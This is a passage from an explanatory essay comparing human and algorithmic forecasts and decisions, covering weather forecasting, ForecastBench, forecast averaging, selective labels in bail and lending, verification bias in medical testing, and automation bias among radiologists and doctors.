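Some of the lost accuracy was deliberate. Models can shift a storm's predicted track back and forth every six or twelve hours, but officials planning an evacuation need a steadier forecast, so the center moves its forecast gradually and accepts some extra error. Lowry gives the example of Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026. DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors than the official forecast, but at first its track jumped around far more. An official track is therefore partly an action, like a decision to recall a woman after screening, and the storm's path can't show how much accuracy is worth giving up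 for a steadier forecast. The center could separate the prediction from the action by also logging each forecaster's best guess.

Forecasters may still have an advantage in predicting *rapid intensification*, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. Between 2023 and 2025, the official forecasts caught more of these episodes than the models in the comparison, and scored better when false alarms were also counted. DeepMind's model was in use for only the last of those seasons, so this is weak evidence about how forecasters compare with AI. But forecasters do have private information. Dan Brown, who heads operations at the center, says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that specialists use live aircraft and satellite data to judge a storm's current structure.

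The evidence favours people more clearly in river forecasting. Tran, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Forecasters-in-the-Loop in Real-Time Flood Forecasting*, compared machine-learning models with the forecasts issued by a centre covering California and Nevada. The centre's forecasts were better up to 96 hours ahead, even when the models received the actual rainfall and the centre had only biased rainfall forecasts. But the centre's forecasters work with a conventional river model, so the result doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the forecasters themselves.

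Extreme weather is another possible reason to distrust AI models. A study described in Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* found that they tend to forecast temperatures that are too low during record heat and too high during record cold. Their errors were larger when records were broken by wider margins. Forecasters know that margin only afterwards, so a deferral rule would have to rely on an advance sign, such as a physics-based model's prediction of a record. The rule would also have to be tested on days when the predicted record didn't occur, because testing it only on record days would make a model that predicts records too often look accurate.

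Forecasters may not have a usable record, even with so many resolved cases. In *Forecaster perspectives on model quality and verification at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute*, Remes, Køltzow and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 50 forecasters. The forecasters' most important source of knowledge about the models was their own experience on shift, and they were confident in 81% of their written judgments of model quality. They asked for tools that would show, during a shift, how the models had done in similar past situations.

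### Managers and sales forecasts

Companies often let managers adjust a statistical forecast of demand. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. In three of them, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests the managers were too optimistic.

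This is more useful to a company than the temperature record was to the Weather Prediction Center, because whether the person or the model is more accurate depends on the kind of override. A company could accept large downward adjustments, ignore small ones and ask for a reason before accepting a large increase.

However, sales are a less independent test of forecasts than temperatures are. If a manager lowers a forecast and the company makes fewer units, it can't sell more than it made, so the lower forecast may look right even if customers wanted more. This could explain some of the apparent advantage of downward adjustments.

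### Have AI systems caught up with the best forecasters?

For world events such as elections and interest-rate decisions, the nearest thing to the Weather Prediction Center's archive is ForecastBench. This ongoing test compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records of predicting many kinds of events. Half of its questions are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from sources such as share prices. The other half are *market questions*, taken from sites where people bet on or predict future events.

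In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16). These p-values show only that the data can't rule out equal accuracy. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

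Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected a week later in *Not So Fast*, which points out that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to their usual method. The institute acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable with time and has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

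The frozen baseline also creates a problem for learning when to defer. The superforecasters and the 2026 systems have answered no questions in common, so the institute compares them by adjusting for difficulty, and the comparison contains no disagreements between them.

An earlier test did use shared questions. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a system built from language models on the 498 questions from July 2024. The system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The system made its forecasts after many of the events had happened, so the researchers had to keep later news out of its searches. They estimate that about 1.65% of search results still contained some of it, and that this hardly affected the score.

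### A model that repeats the market price

ForecastBench shows participants the current market price for each market question. If a contract pays a dollar when an event happens, a price of 36 cents amounts to a forecast of about 36%. A model can therefore score well by repeating the market's forecast. According to Good Judgment, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

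Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what copying would earn. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which 100 is perfect and always saying 50% gives 50. In August 2026 the figures for market questions were:

| Forecaster | Index |
| --- | --- |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
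| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The test models got most of their apparent skill from the market price they were shown, and they would generally have done better to submit that price unchanged. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. This comparison was slightly unfair to the models because it used the price on the day the forecasts were due, ten days after the price they saw. Against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard still did no better than simply copying that price.

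No entry demonstrably beat the market after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before that correction. Both were already central to the dispute before the analysis, which is some reason to take the uncorrected p-values seriously.

A model that copies the market's forecasts exactly never disagrees with the market, so a record of its forecasts can't show when to follow one over the other. If a person says 50% where the model and the market both say 80%, the person's disagreement with the model shows only how the person compares with the market. A company that learned from this record to trust the model would be disappointed when it asked about its own product launch, because there would be no market forecast to copy.

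Dominus notes that similar numbers don't prove a model copied the market, because it might have reached the same conclusion from the same news. People saw the prices too, and one superforecaster wrote that the market's 36% seemed "about right". Asking for a forecast before showing the price would separate the two explanations, just as asking doctors for an answer before they see an AI's advice makes it possible to measure how much they rely on it.

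### Why averaging can beat choosing a side

In a harder test, Alur, Stadie and colleagues withheld market prices from their system. The test covered 322 heavily traded questions about politics, economics and technology, each forecast on five dates, for a total of 1,610 forecasts. The system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111, where lower is better, so the market was the better choice for anyone who had to use the same source for every question. But a weighted average of the two, with about one-third of the weight on the system and two-thirds on the market, scored 0.106.

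The reason is a piece of algebra. Let *A* and *B* be the two parties' Brier scores, *w* the weight on the first party, and *D* the average squared difference between their forecasts. The weighted average then scores exactly

*wA* + (1 − *w*)*B* − *w*(1 − *w*)*D*.

The first two terms add up to a value between the two scores, here about 0.116. The third term lowers the result when the system and the market disagree. It must have been about 0.010 to bring the result down to 0.106, which implies that the two typically differed by about 20 percentage points.

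So the less accurate party should get some weight whenever *D* is larger than the gap between the two scores. Here *D* was about 0.045 and the gap 0.015. If a model copies the market, *D* is zero and averaging its forecasts with the market's doesn't improve the score.

An invented example shows when choosing one forecast is better than averaging two. Two events both happen. The model gave them 90% and 50%, and the market gave them 50% and 90%. The model and the market each score 0.13 (lower is better), while the average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. Someone who always picked the better forecast would score 0.01, but someone who picked at random would score 0.13 on average. To beat the average forecast, the chooser has to pick correctly more than two-thirds of the time.

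Language models seem to find it hard to judge which forecast to trust. The AIA system produces ten separate forecasts for each question. On the 498 ForecastBench questions, a language model asked to read all ten and pick the best scored 0.119, while averaging them scored 0.114 (lower is better). The best method scored 0.1125. It had a model identify what the forecasts disagreed about, search for facts that could settle it, and change the average only when it was highly confident. This resembles Meehl's broken-leg case, in which one forecaster knows a decisive fact that the other lacks. If one forecaster knows that an election has been cancelled, averaging its forecast with an uninformed one makes it worse.

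Averaging doesn't always help. On 76 easier market questions from ForecastBench, the AIA system scored 0.075, the market scored 0.097, and combining them gave 0.079, slightly worse than the system alone. The 1,610 forecasts in the harder test cover only 322 questions, so the gain there is less certain than it would be if each forecast were about a different question.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though. *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025) reports that adding an AI weather model to a blend of two traditional ones improved the blend even where the AI model was less accurate than one of them. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), people and programs traded in markets on whether scientific findings would replicate. Across a fairly small set of studies, markets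 with both people and programs were overall at least as accurate as those with only one or the other.

A clinic must either recall a woman or not. If the reader's and the model's probabilities are both calibrated, it can average them first and then compare the result with its threshold for recall.

### Which people gain from working with a model?

A formula can average two forecasts, but people who use a chatbot usually combine its answer with their own in their heads. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, tested this in a pilot study with questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money. The main experiment placed 78 adults in teams of three, some with a language model and some without. Each person entered their own forecasts. Ming later sorted those with a model by how they had used it:

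| Group | People | Average Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No model | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The 42 people with a model averaged about 0.136 overall, only slightly better than people without one and much worse than the models alone. Those who used the model to check a guess did worse than if they had said 50% every time. Ming's notes suggest that they used it to reinforce their guesses instead of challenging them.

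The nine people who reasoned with the model did better than any of the four models alone. Ming describes them as matching or exceeding the market, but their average was slightly worse than the market's. They scored much higher than the other model users on questionnaires about curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing things from other people's perspectives. General cognitive ability predicted accuracy among people working without a model, but not among those with one.

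These results are a weak basis for deciding whom to train or trust. The two most striking groups have only nine people each, and teammates discussed the questions, so their forecasts weren't independent. Ming did not assign anyone a way of working, so the successful nine might have done well with any method. The study also did not fix when people forecast relative to the market price, and a few extra days of news can matter a lot. Many of the questions were probably close to settled already, given the market's score of 0.035. Ming is preparing a larger study that will define the working styles in advance and, where feasible, assign people to them.

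## Which disagreements are ever resolved, and how does that bias the record?

Weather forecasters find out the next day's temperature whatever they predicted, but bail courts find out who was right in only some disagreements between judges and algorithms. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, often after an algorithm has recommended one or the other. Only if the judge releases the defendant can the court see whether that person commits *pretrial misconduct*, which means missing a hearing or getting arrested for a new crime. Researchers can therefore use the record to check a judge's decisions to release people the algorithm would have detained, but not decisions to detain people it would have released.

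Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem *selective labels* in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it at a company that made small loans. Repayment data showed who was right when a loan officer approved an application that the AI system would have refused, but not when the officer refused one that the system would have approved, because no loan was made.

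A numerical example shows how far the visible cases can mislead. Suppose a judge and an algorithm disagree about 1,000 defendants:

| Judge | Algorithm | Defendants | Would commit misconduct | Judge right | Outcome known? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Releases | Would detain | 500 | 125 | 375 | Yes |
| Detains | Would release | 500 | 75 | 75 | No |

In the cases with a known outcome, the judge is right 75% of the time. Over all 1,000 cases, the judge is right only 45% of the time and the algorithm 55%. Misconduct is fairly rare, so whichever of them favours release is usually right, and the judge favoured release in every case with a known outcome.

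The judge and the algorithm would each release 500 of these people, so the fair comparison is between the 125 who commit misconduct after the judge releases them and the 75 who would have done so if the algorithm had released them. The court knows only the first number. The judge is right in 375 of the 1,000 cases if nobody in the second row would have committed misconduct, and in 875 if everybody would have. The record is compatible with both figures, and collecting more cases of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range.

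*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but weren't observed from outcomes that never happened. A tumour is there whether or not anyone does a biopsy, so a later test may still find it, but a refused borrower never had a loan to default on. The distinction matters in practice because a hospital can go back and test more patients, while a court can't go back and release last year's defendants.

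### Verification bias

Medical researchers studied a version of this problem decades before machine learning researchers did. *Verification bias* arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients they already suspect of having the disease. For example, doctors typically recommend a prostate biopsy only to men whose blood level of PSA, a protein made by the prostate, is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* points out that this leaves little information about how many men below the threshold have cancer.

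*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that when few patients with negative results have their diagnosis checked, a test's sensitivity looks too high, because most of the cases it missed never come to light, and its specificity looks too low. Its example is a lung scan for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had the definitive X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the investigators relied on the absence of any sign of a clot during follow-up.

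The usual correction comes from the statisticians Colin Begg and Robert Greenes. It takes the share of verified patients who have the disease, separately for each test result, and applies that share to the unverified patients with the same result. Suppose 1,000 people take a test:

| Test result | Patients | Verified | Diseased among the verified | Estimated diseased overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
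| Positive | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Negative | 900 | 90 | 9 | 90 |

Among verified patients, the test caught 60 of 69 cases, a sensitivity of 87%. After the correction, it caught 60 of 150, or 40%, and its specificity rose from 67% to 95%.

The correction assumes that the 90 verified patients are typical of all 900 with a negative result. If doctors picked them because they looked ill, the 10% rate of disease among them is too high for the rest, and the true sensitivity is somewhere between 40% and 87%. The corrected estimate is also unstable when the test misses few cases. Each missed case among the 90 counts as ten among the 900, so if verification found two missed cases instead of one, the estimated sensitivity would fall from 86% to 75%. In the PSA paper's simulations, the correction was inadequate when there were few false negatives.

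In a disagreement record, the "test result" is the combination of both parties' answers. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the correction to three screening tests jointly, and a doctor and a model can be treated as two such tests. If a hospital biopsies everyone the doctor flags but only a tenth of those the model alone flags, each biopsy in the latter group should count ten times. Researchers must also decide what counts as verification. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, which concerns breast lumps, accepts only tissue results and treats patients who had only follow-up as unverified.

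### A model that learns only from tested patients

Selective testing can distort a model's predictions as well as its score. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found models that ranked tested patients well but untested patients worse than chance. They trained three models to predict who received a stent or bypass from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The training data came from emergency patients whose doctors had ordered an invasive examination of the heart's arteries.

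Their AUROC, the chance of scoring a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, was 0.74 to 0.77 among patients who had the examination. For patients whose doctors had ordered neither this examination nor a stress test, the researchers checked who had a serious cardiac event within 30 days. The AUROC for this group was 0.38 to 0.48, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

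Some heart disease, such as unstable angina, can leave the ECG normal. Patients with a normal ECG usually get the invasive examination only if something else, such as their symptoms, worries the doctor. Among examined patients, a normal ECG therefore goes with a raised chance of this kind of disease, although it doesn't in the population as a whole. With the numbers that Schubert and colleagues used in a simulation, this selection multiplies the odds of disease that the ECG can't detect by about six among examined patients whose ECGs look least suspicious, and leaves the odds unchanged among those whose ECGs look most suspicious.

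The result can't be due only to the two groups of patients having different outcome measures, or to a cardiac event being an imperfect sign of missed disease. Models trained on kinds of heart attack that show on an ECG predicted the same events in the untested patients fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, while one trained on unstable angina scored 0.31. A hospital that checked only its resolved cases would have approved the three original models, and their predictions would have misled it about the patients its doctors had decided not to test.

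### Late outcomes, complaints and missing human answers

Delay biases a record even when every outcome is eventually known. A three-year loan can default in its first month but can't be fully repaid on schedule until its last. After one year, a lender that scores only finished loans will see mostly defaults, while one that counts every running loan as good will count too few defaults. Short follow-up in breast screening caused a similar undercount.

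Some organisations learn of an error only when someone complains. Suppose a benefits office reviews a decision only if the claimant appeals. Claimants have a reason to appeal a wrongful refusal but not a wrongful payment. A caseworker who refuses claims that the model would have paid will then seem to make more mistakes than one who pays claims that the model would have refused. Predictive policing has a related gap because police discover crimes only where they are deployed, as Wei (2020) notes in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*.

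The human answer can be missing as well as the outcome. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, use online fraud detection as their example. A model handles most purchases, and analysts see only a small fraction, perhaps the most difficult 5%. If the company declines a purchase, it never learns whether it was fraudulent. The log then looks like this:

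| Who decided | Decision | Model's answer | Analyst's answer | Truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Approve | Known | Missing | Known |
| Model | Decline | Known | Missing | Missing |
| Analyst | Approve | Known | Known | Known |
| Analyst | Decline | Known | Known | Missing |

Only the purchases that analysts approved have all three facts, and these are disagreements only where the model leaned towards declining. Most learning-to-defer methods need the person's answer for every training case. One can try to predict the analysts' answers for the rest, but their answers on the hardest purchases are a poor guide to how they would handle easy ones. Leitão and colleagues conclude that a company can't use these methods to update a deferral system from the log that system produces.

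Some disagreements also disappear before anyone can log them, when a person sees the model's advice first and adopts it.

### Borrowing outcomes from lenient judges

Judges differ in how many people they release, so a more lenient judge's record can supply some of the outcomes missing from a stricter judge's record. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses this idea to compare judges with an algorithm, assuming that the judges receive similar mixes of cases.

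Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 15 of them commit misconduct, while a stricter judge releases 80 of 100 and 13 do. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 by risk and detains the ten riskiest. The court already knows how those ten behaved, because the lenient judge released them. If four of them committed misconduct, the algorithm's 80 releases include 11 cases of misconduct, two fewer than the stricter judge's 80.

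*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied this kind of comparison to bail in New York City and found that an algorithm could do substantially better than judges working alone. The method doesn't require guessing unseen outcomes, but it tests the algorithm only as a second filter. The ten people whom the lenient judge detained stay in jail even if the algorithm would have released them. If the judge had good reasons for detaining them that weren't in the algorithm's data, the algorithm's results benefit from that private information.

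### Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) set out to estimate the missing outcomes. They studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant on factors such as age, earlier arrests and pending charges, and recommended detaining about 16% of them. The judges saw the recommendations but could ignore them. They released 54% of the people the algorithm would have detained and detained 12% of those it would have released. These percentages imply about 3,300 overrides with a known outcome and 3,800 without one.

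The study has four steps:

1. *Use the rota.* Judges worked in shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place came before a lenient or a strict judge more or less by chance. Differences between judges on comparable shifts should therefore reflect the judges and not their defendants.
2. *Extrapolate to full release.* Take every defendant below a certain risk score. For each judge, plot the share of them released against the misconduct rate of those released. Then draw a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The height of the line there estimates how often these defendants would have committed misconduct if all of them had gone free.
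3. *Repeat for other scores.* An algorithm with a cutoff at that score would release exactly these people, so the estimate is also the algorithm's misconduct rate. Other cutoffs give its rate at other levels of release.
4. *Compare at equal release rates.* A judge who releases 80% of defendants is compared with the algorithm set to release 80%.

Without the last step, the comparison would mix skill with values. A judge may agree with the algorithm about who is riskier and override it only because they want to detain more people. At an equal release rate, such a judge has the same misconduct rate as the algorithm. The rates differ only if the judge ranks defendants differently. The comparison doesn't settle how many people to detain for each offence prevented, which is a decision for whoever has the authority to make it.

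The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though this estimate is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points compared with 6 for the 90% figure.

The differences between judges were not due to luck alone. Judges' performance relative to the algorithm in the first half of their cases had a correlation of 0.64 with their performance in the second half, after adjusting for noise. But there was too little data to estimate reliably how well any particular judge did.

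One estimate suggests that the judges often detained the wrong people. Among the 83% of defendants who went free, 15.9% committed misconduct. The extrapolation puts the rate at 14.7% if everyone had gone free, which implies that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one point, and a small change in it greatly changes the figure for the detained. They could have been as risky as the people who went free, or somewhat riskier.

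### What distinguished the best judges

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar risk scores, and gave similar weight to the facts it used. Years of experience and political affiliation didn't predict performance. The only characteristic that did was a past career in law enforcement. Judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

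The difference seems to come from how the judges used private information. Weaker judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release defendants with aggravating factors, such as a perceived threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct. They also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often, while better judges more often required supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. In a survey, weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

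Angelova and colleagues also studied how judges reacted to a shocking but uninformative event, a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release in another case. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

These contrasts are only suggestive, partly because the "better" group is broad. It includes every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so some of them probably did worse. As a group, though, these judges had a misconduct rate 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the other judges' rate was 3.5 points above it. A court could use the findings to train judges, for instance to consider what a defendant can afford before setting money bail.

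### What the results depend on

This method depends on the extrapolation being right. Hardly any extrapolation is needed at low risk scores, where some judges released everyone, but more is needed at higher scores. When the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

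Differences in skill can also bias methods that compare strict judges with lenient ones. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an invented example in which the judge who finds the most people liable is also the most accurate. Comparing that judge with the others then mixes the effects of strictness and accuracy. Angelova and colleagues allow judges to differ in skill, but they assume that the average relation between release and misconduct holds beyond the range they can observe.

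The study also assumes that the judges' only aim was to prevent misconduct. The law there requires this, but judges might have cared more about violent crime than about missed hearings, or more about some defendants than others. The results changed little when the researchers counted only new crimes or only violent ones, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. Within groups of defendants separated by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

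The results may apply less well in other settings. These judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted under five minutes and seldom involved a prosecutor. The report included some facts that the algorithm didn't use, such as a detailed description of the charges, but the judges could learn little beyond it. Judges who question defendants and hear arguments might override the algorithm more successfully.

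### Randomising the advice

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report less favourable results for a different algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, a formula based on age and criminal history. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, they chose at random which cases came with its advice. A judge could demand cash bail or release the person on a signature.

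A randomised trial can measure the difference in errors between its two arms even when the error rate in each is unknown. Suppose each arm has 1,000 defendants, and the same unknown number *N* in each would behave well if released on a signature. Without advice, the judge releases 600 of them, so the other *N* − 600 face cash bail unnecessarily. With advice, the judge releases 620, which leaves *N* − 620. The advice has therefore spared 20 people unnecessary cash bail, whatever *N* is.

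In the trial, the advice made the judge agree with the formula somewhat more often but did not significantly improve the decisions. Without advice, the judge was usually more lenient than the formula when they disagreed. In 195 of 943 cases the formula recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, while in 89 the formula recommended a signature bond and the judge chose cash bail.

The formula alone didn't decide any defendant's case in the trial, so its error rate can only be bounded. D'Amour shows that, with a single arm and equally serious errors, the gap between the bounds is twice the share of cases that the person refused and the algorithm would have accepted. Either the person or the algorithm was wrong in each of these cases, but nobody knows which. The 89 cases are 9.4% of the total, so the bounds would be about 19 percentage points apart. Pooling the two arms narrows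 them. From the results, Ben-Michael and colleagues could still conclude that the formula alone would have made more errors than the judge in predicting missed hearings and new violent crimes.

This conflicts with Angelova and colleagues less directly than it seems to. The formula recommended cash bail in 36% of cases and the judge imposed it in 25%, so the trial did not compare them at equal rates. Many of the formula's extra errors were unnecessary demands for cash, which a more lenient threshold might have avoided. The studies also involved different algorithms, courts and judges. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on risk tools in criminal courts and finds mixed results from comparisons of people with algorithms, and little evidence about when overrides help.

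### Paying for the missing outcomes

The most dependable remedy is a random audit, which resolves a random sample of the cases that would otherwise be missing from the record. A lender can approve a random few of the applications it would have refused, and a hospital can offer a scan to a random few of the patients it would have sent home.

In the example at the start of this section, the algorithm is better if fewer than 25% of the 500 detained defendants would have committed misconduct. Suppose the court releases 50 of them at random and 8 commit misconduct. That is 16%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 29%, so the true rate could still be above 25%. With 200 releases and 30 cases of misconduct, the interval is about 11% to 21%, which favours the algorithm. Those releases lead to 30 missed hearings or new arrests that detention would have prevented, but they also keep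 170 people who commit no misconduct out of jail. Because this kind of audit affects who goes free, it needs legal authority as well as a statistical justification.

Wei asks how long a lender should keep making risky loans to get such information. A lender might need 80% of a group of borrowers to repay and have seen 7 out of 9 (78%) do so. If it then stops lending to the group, it will never find out that the true rate is, say, 85%. Wei proves that a lender who values future profits somewhat less than present ones should start leniently, become stricter as evidence accumulates, and at some point may stop for good. A lender who cares only about long-run average profit should always keep some chance of lending.

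*To Defer or Not to Defer?* applies similar logic to a question-answering system that gets feedback only on the questions it sends to experts. The system starts from a pessimistic estimate of its language model's accuracy and keeps asking experts until the evidence justifies stopping. If the estimate were too optimistic, the system would stop asking and would not discover the model's errors.

### Weights, rewards and expert agreement

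Other methods try to learn more from the cases already resolved. *Importance weighting* counts each one in inverse proportion to its chance of being resolved. If judges release one in four defendants of some type, each released defendant counts as four. Like the Begg and Greenes correction, which uses the same idea, this method assumes that released defendants resemble detained ones in every relevant way that isn't on file.

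Weighting also needs *overlap*, meaning that every type of case has a real chance of being resolved. If judges release only one defendant in 200 of a certain type, that person's behaviour has to represent all 200, and if they release none, there is nobody to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that overlap often fails in these settings. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. A random audit avoids both problems because its designer sets each case's chance of being resolved.

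De-Arteaga and colleagues propose treating experts' decisions as the truth in cases where experts always make the same decision. They tested this on calls to a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports to investigate. If a model of the workers' behaviour gave a case less than a 5% chance of investigation, the method labelled it as one where the child would not later be removed from home. This made little difference on the real data, because the workers were seldom so consistent in dismissing a report. It helped considerably on partly simulated data in which they were consistent and right. However, if experts agree because they share a prejudice, the method treats that prejudice as truth and trains the model on it.

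*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that learns from the rewards of past human actions, so it doesn't need a record of who was right. From a log of those actions and rewards, it learns both how to act and which future cases to leave to a person. A fraud department could include declined purchases in such a log by recording that they brought in nothing, but a reward of zero leaves out the cost of turning away an honest customer. The method also relies on weighting, so it can't learn the value of an action that nobody took. For those cases, Gao and colleagues fall back on the experts' consistent choices, and they send cases unlike any in the log to a person.

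### Allowing for hidden information

None of these corrections works if people acted on private information that also predicts the outcome. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that one can estimate an algorithm's performance exactly if there is overlap and no relevant hidden information, but can generally only bound it when a judge sees more than the record contains.

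Bounds don't overstate what the data show, but they can be too wide to use. When Angelova and colleagues assumed nothing about detained defendants, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. Narrowing this range to a useful estimate required both the assignment of judges by rota and the extrapolation.

Another approach is to test whether any private information could justify a judge's decisions. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) applied such a test, developed by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, to bail decisions in New York City. The test starts from the assumption that judges predict accurately from the file and whatever else they know, then checks whether their decisions are consistent with it. Suppose that 40% of the people a judge releases from one group miss their hearings, while lenient judges' records show that at most 20% of the people the judge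 detains from another group would have missed theirs. If missed hearings are all that matters, no private information can justify these decisions, because the judge could have reduced missed hearings by detaining some of the first group and releasing some of the second. The test can detect such mistakes but can't show who was right in a particular case.

### Cases that no correction can recover

Some disagreements stay unresolved whatever the method. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a comatose patient because they expect no recovery, and the patient dies. If a model had predicted recovery, nobody can find out whether it was right. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) treats this as an especially serious case of selective labels. It uses experts' opinions about what might have happened,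 but does not give every patient a single corrected outcome.

If some doctors continue treatment in similar cases, their patients provide evidence about the group, though not about the patient who died. If every doctor withdraws support after a certain test result, there are no continued-treatment cases to weight. The experts' agreement doesn't show that their prediction is right, because acting on it ensures that no patient survives to contradict it. Only a change in practice would show whether some of those patients could have recovered.

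## Do people follow aids too much or too little, and does feedback correct them?

A hospital may learn from its record that the model is the better guide for some patients, but this helps only if doctors follow the model for those patients and not for the others. In experiments, people have followed wrong advice and rejected a model that was clearly better than they were. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 studies that measured people alone, an algorithm alone, and people with the algorithm's help. People with the algorithm's help did best in only 16.

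### Following wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
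| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was correct, but when it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced. The table doesn't include readings made without a suggestion, so the radiologists might have made some of these errors anyway. The system's first ten suggestions were also all correct, which gave the radiologists an unusually misleading introduction to it. It was correct in only 28 of the last 40 cases, and a system with that accuracy would get its first ten right only about 3% of the time.

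Doctors make similar mistakes with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%.

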